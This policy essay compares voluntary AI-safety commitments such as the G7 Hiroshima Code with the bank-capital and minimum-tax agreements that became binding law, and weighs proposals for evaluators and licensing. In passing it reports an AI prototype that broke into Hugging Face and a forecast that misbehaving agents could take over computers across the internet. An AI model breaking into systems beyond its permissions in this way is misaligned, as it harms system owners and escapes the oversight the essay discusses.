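Non-binding commitments can get rival governments to agree on subjects and definitions within months, and later laws can borrow the wording. They are much less effective at getting anyone to accept a burden. G7 and G20 agreements on bank capital and corporate tax did become enforceable law, but in those cases governments had an agreed number to enforce and ways to make staying out expensive, neither of which exists yet for AI safety.

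### The case for voluntary texts

Lawyers call non-binding commitments "soft law". Defenders of soft law claim that governments can agree on it quickly and revise it easily, that they accept it when they would refuse a treaty, and that it gives later laws a common vocabulary.

The argument that non-binding commitments can be agreed faster than laws is most persuasive for a technology that changes faster than legislatures can act. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, describes how slowly politics moves. Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* argues that legislators often act before anyone understands the problem, whereas soft law lets governments experiment and drop what fails. The G7 wrote the Hiroshima Code in five months, while the EU needed more than three years for its AI Act.

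The G7 was quick partly because it left out the hardest question, how much danger is too much, which it still hasn't answered. Governments can also impose binding measures quickly when they want to, as the American government did when it restricted two Anthropic models three days after their launch. Amodei thinks the slowness of legislatures is a reason to start on legislation rather than do without it.

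*Soft law 2.0*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that voluntary programmes are easy to revise because any organisation can start or amend one. Such programmes can come before regulation, add to it or replace it. In practice, the G7 has not revised the Code since 2023 and the G20 annex still has its 2019 wording, while the EU amended the AI Act, which is binding, two years after adopting it. The OECD did update its principles, because its Council had ordered a review and its staff could carry one out. Whether a text gets revised seems to depend more on a deadline and available staff than on whether it is binding.

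The third claim, that states will accept soft law when they would reject a treaty, has the most support from scholars. Vabulas and Snidal (2020) study "informal intergovernmental organizations", such as the G20, in which high-level officials meet regularly without a treaty or a permanent secretariat. States can organise in this way without giving up autonomy to a higher body. *Supply of informal international governance* argues that this appeals to them especially during rapid change, when binding duties could come to work against their interests. For example, a treaty on AI testing might let foreign inspectors into American laboratories, which the United States could regret if China then took the lead.

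Vabulas and Snidal (2020), in *Informal IGOs as Mediators of Power Shifts*, argue that informal groups let states bargain while the balance of power is changing, without fixing the result in a permanent institution. In their chapter *Soft Pooling* (2024), they explain that members of such groups decide together but take on no legal obligation and give no international body the authority to act for them. This may be the only kind of AI agreement that the United States, China and Russia would all accept at present.

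A government may accept a non-binding text because it changes nothing, so wide agreement is weak evidence that the text has an effect. The EU and China both supported the Chapel Hill texts in September 2026, and neither had to change a law.

The claim about vocabulary is easier to check. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, a paper from the British international law institute BIICL, predicts that non-binding norms will shape later regulation, and legislators in several places have copied the OECD's definition of an AI system. Konstantinos Komaitis went further after the Johannesburg summit. In the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*, he called governance norms "sticky" and warned that the United States, which was absent, would find them hard to change later. Less than a year afterwards, the American hosts left the Johannesburg promises on Africa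 out of their texts, and the other ministers accepted the omission. The OECD definition has lasted better, probably because legislators wrote it into statutes.

A shared non-binding text can also get in the way of binding law. In *Hard v. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack criticise earlier scholars for treating hard and soft law almost entirely as alternatives or complements, and show that the two often work against each other. In 2023, for example, France, Germany and Italy cited the Hiroshima Process when they opposed binding EU rules for large AI models.

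### The case against them

The most serious complaint is that nobody verifies whether companies keep their commitments. The OECD publishes the companies' Hiroshima reports without checking the substance. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, since a few companies competing for customers and investors have a strong incentive to cut corners.

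Defenders reply that concern for reputation can partly substitute for inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies, he says, then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because good researchers are scarce, but Amodei runs the company that benefits. Reputational pressure also works only for practices that outsiders can see. For example, a job candidate can find out whether a company publishes safety reports, but not whether anyone reads the alerts from its test environment at night.

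Procurement could do more, by making voluntary commitments enforceable. A health ministry buying an AI system could require bidders to complete a Hiroshima report, then write their testing promises into the contract. If the supplier broke those promises, the ministry could cancel the contract or claim damages. This needs no treaty and often no new law. However, a purchase contract normally covers the product, not the supplier's experiments, so it would probably not have covered the OpenAI prototype that broke into Hugging Face. A government that depends on one of a few suppliers may also be unable to insist on such terms.

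If every member has to agree, the least willing one also limits what the group can commit to. In Paris in May 2026, American resistance helped to change "sustainability" to "resource efficiency". Willing governments can respond by forming a smaller group around a single issue, a practice that the Policy Center for the New South's *Évian 2026* (2026) calls "flexible geometry". The Paris Call of November 2026, for example, has firmer wording on evaluating models than anything the G7 has agreed, but the American government, which has the most power over the leading developers, did not sign it.

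Each new presidency can also change the agenda. Safety was mostly absent from the 2025 Canadian summit, as two RAND Europe analysts complained in Tech Policy Press, although the G7 had written the Hiroshima Code less than two years earlier. But a later host can bring a subject back, as France did with loss of control in October 2026, and the OECD keeps collecting company reports whoever holds the presidency. This is reassuring over a decade, but less so for a company deciding whether to start a three-year security programme at the G7's request.

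Finally, most countries are not in the G7, a complaint that predates the group's work on AI. Vabulas and Snidal (2014) quote critics who mocked the group, then the G8, as a "global hot-tub party" and a private club for the rich. They also cite defenders, including John Kirton, who saw it as a modern concert of democratic leaders. Kirton's work on compliance with AI commitments is also fairly favourable to the G7.

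France tried to answer the complaint in 2026. It invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to take part throughout the summit cycle, including in some of the preparatory talks between sherpas, according to the Policy Center for the New South. The Moroccan think tank sees this as more than symbolic but thinks such arrangements still raise serious questions about legitimacy and representation. The host chooses the guests, and the guests cannot block a text. South Africa's experience shows that full membership of the G20 is not much more secure.

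The complaint is stronger on fairness than on effectiveness. Most leading AI developers outside China are based in G7 countries, so those governments could accomplish a lot by themselves. But according to the Tech Policy Press analysis, a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another, and the model can then do damage in a third. People in the third country bear part of the risk and have no say in the rules.

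### How two promises became law

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors with no legal authority, wrote a stricter standard for bank capital called Basel III. Capital is the funding that comes from a bank's owners and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. G20 leaders endorsed the standard in Seoul in November 2010. It raised the minimum for the highest-quality capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5%. A bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets therefore needs at least €4.5 billion of this capital, and €7 billion to avoid limits on paying dividends.

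The United States and the EU both turned the standard into binding rules in 2013. The Basel Committee then examined its members' rules and published grades. In 2014 it judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. The committee could not punish the EU, and the EU did not correct everything. Investors and other supervisors could still see exactly where the EU's rules fell short, but nobody can see such shortfalls under the G7's AI commitments.

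The minimum corporate tax moved faster. G7 finance ministers backed a rate of at least 15% in June 2021. By October, 136 countries and territories had agreed to it in a forum run by the OECD and the G20, and G20 leaders endorsed it in Rome that month. The EU adopted a directive in 2022, and the first national laws applied from the start of 2024.

The 15% global minimum tax is designed to work even if some countries stay out. Suppose a large multinational earns €100 million in a territory that taxes it at 5%. Leaving aside some deductions, its home country can collect the €10 million needed to bring the rate up to 15%. If the home country has no such rule, other countries where the group operates can collect the money instead. A government that refuses to join therefore gives up revenue without protecting its companies from the tax.

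Even the global minimum tax was weakened by opposition from the largest economy, the United States. President Trump withdrew American support in January 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on foreign investors. That June the G7 agreed to exempt US-based multinationals from the main rules, and the wider forum accepted the exemption in January 2026. The minimum tax still applies to many other multinationals, so the agreement achieved something, but a powerful member could renegotiate it after other countries had made it law.

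The table compares the conditions that helped in finance and tax with the situation for AI in December 2026.

| Condition | Bank capital | Minimum tax | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agreed number | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | A rate of 15% | None for how safe a model must be |
| Officials who can inspect | Bank supervisors | Tax authorities | The EU's AI Office, and few others with comparable powers |
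| A permanent body that writes the standard | Basel Committee | OECD | The OECD, for principles and questionnaires only |
| A public check on national rules | Published grades | A record of which laws qualify | None |
| A cost for staying out | Less trust from investors and foreign supervisors | Other countries collect the tax | Little, except possible limits on sales in the EU |

The hardest gap to fill is the lack of a numerical measure of a model's danger. The computation thresholds in the laws of the EU, South Korea and California are based on a model's size, but two models of the same size can differ greatly in how well they resist misuse. The G7's talks on comparing risk assessments are an early step towards a usable measure.

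Penalising countries that stay out of an agreement is more a political problem than a technical one. The G7 members other than the United States could in theory ban the sale of any model that had not passed an agreed test. American developers would then lose customers, and that kind of pressure worked in tax. But the United States, the country most able to resist an agreement on AI, also has the most leverage over the others. They rely on American models, which the US government can withhold, as it did in June 2026.

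Bank regulation also followed a disaster. Millions of people lost their jobs or homes because of the 2008 crisis, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that this makes the break-in too easy to dismiss. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as badly behaved, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast is uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, the usual path from summit to national law is too slow. The minimum tax took two and a half years to get from the G7 to the first national laws.

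### Proposals to strengthen or replace the texts

The most modest proposal is to strengthen the Hiroshima Process. The two RAND Europe analysts suggested in Tech Policy Press that G7 members do joint research on dangerous capabilities, extend the Code with co-ordinated disclosure by companies, share intelligence on AI-enabled attacks and develop export controls together. Canada's plan for an international board to evaluate models before release is more ambitious, and France's October statement left open a weaker version, a possible high-level group. These ideas build on existing bodies and depend on the United States, which chairs the G7 in 2027.

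Supporters of the United Nations want a forum in which every country has a seat. In August 2025 the General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue between governments on AI. China and many developing countries favour a central role for the UN, while the American government rejects international control of AI. The panel can assess evidence, but it cannot inspect a company or order it to do anything. According to the Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance*, giving such a body those powers would be difficult, partly because companies regard their technology as secret and governments would have to find an inspector they all trusted.

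The leading companies differ on this too. According to the Policy Center for the New South, Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured a fairly open global approach at Evian, based on technical standards and testing, while Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted closer co-ordination among democracies and tighter export controls on China.

Some AI safety researchers want a treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it can be done safely. Advocates of one detailed draft admit that it would mean giving up valuable uses of AI and the American lead, and that verification could leak sensitive information. They think a race would be worse. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes powerful AI can be built safely and authoritarian states must not build it first. A treaty would need both the United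 States and China to join, and in November Trump rejected global regulation.

Amodei's own plan of November 2026 is for national legislation. People sometimes describe it as licensing, but in the account given by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article, it is the outside testers who might need a licence, not the developers. The plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- They would assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
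- The government or licensed testers would test models and could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that crossed set capability thresholds could not proceed without matching gains in safety and security.

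This goes far beyond the Hiroshima Code. The duty to assess internal use would cover prototypes like OpenAI's, and someone outside the company could say no. The embedded evaluators are modelled on bank supervisors, but a bank supervisor can check capital against a legal minimum, whereas an AI evaluator would, at least at first, mainly check a company against its own promises.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait during which it may use a new frontier model for safety work but not for research on making later models more capable. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could drop them if a competitor pulled ahead, which is a fair argument for putting them into law.

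The plan has support from the companies it would regulate. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours one Saturday in September. Around the start of December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from new competitors.

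That suspicion is reasonable. Karpf noted in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public. Parekh writes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading when Amodei announced the November plan. Investors may have thought the rules would hold back competitors, or that a careful company would keep its customers. We can't tell which from one morning's trading. But a rule can benefit Anthropic and still make AI safer, so the company's motive does not settle whether Congress should pass it.

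The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing sector regulators, as it argued in Chapel Hill, and to let developers supervise themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws. Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

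Like the Hiroshima Code, the accord has a basic weakness in that no authority can enforce it. But the American government and several of the most important developers support it, and it overlaps with Amodei's plan on outside evaluators. The G7 could build on that overlap in 2027 by revising the Code to ask developers to give evaluators continuing access, not just a chance to test a model before release. It could do this without waiting for a treaty or for Congress.
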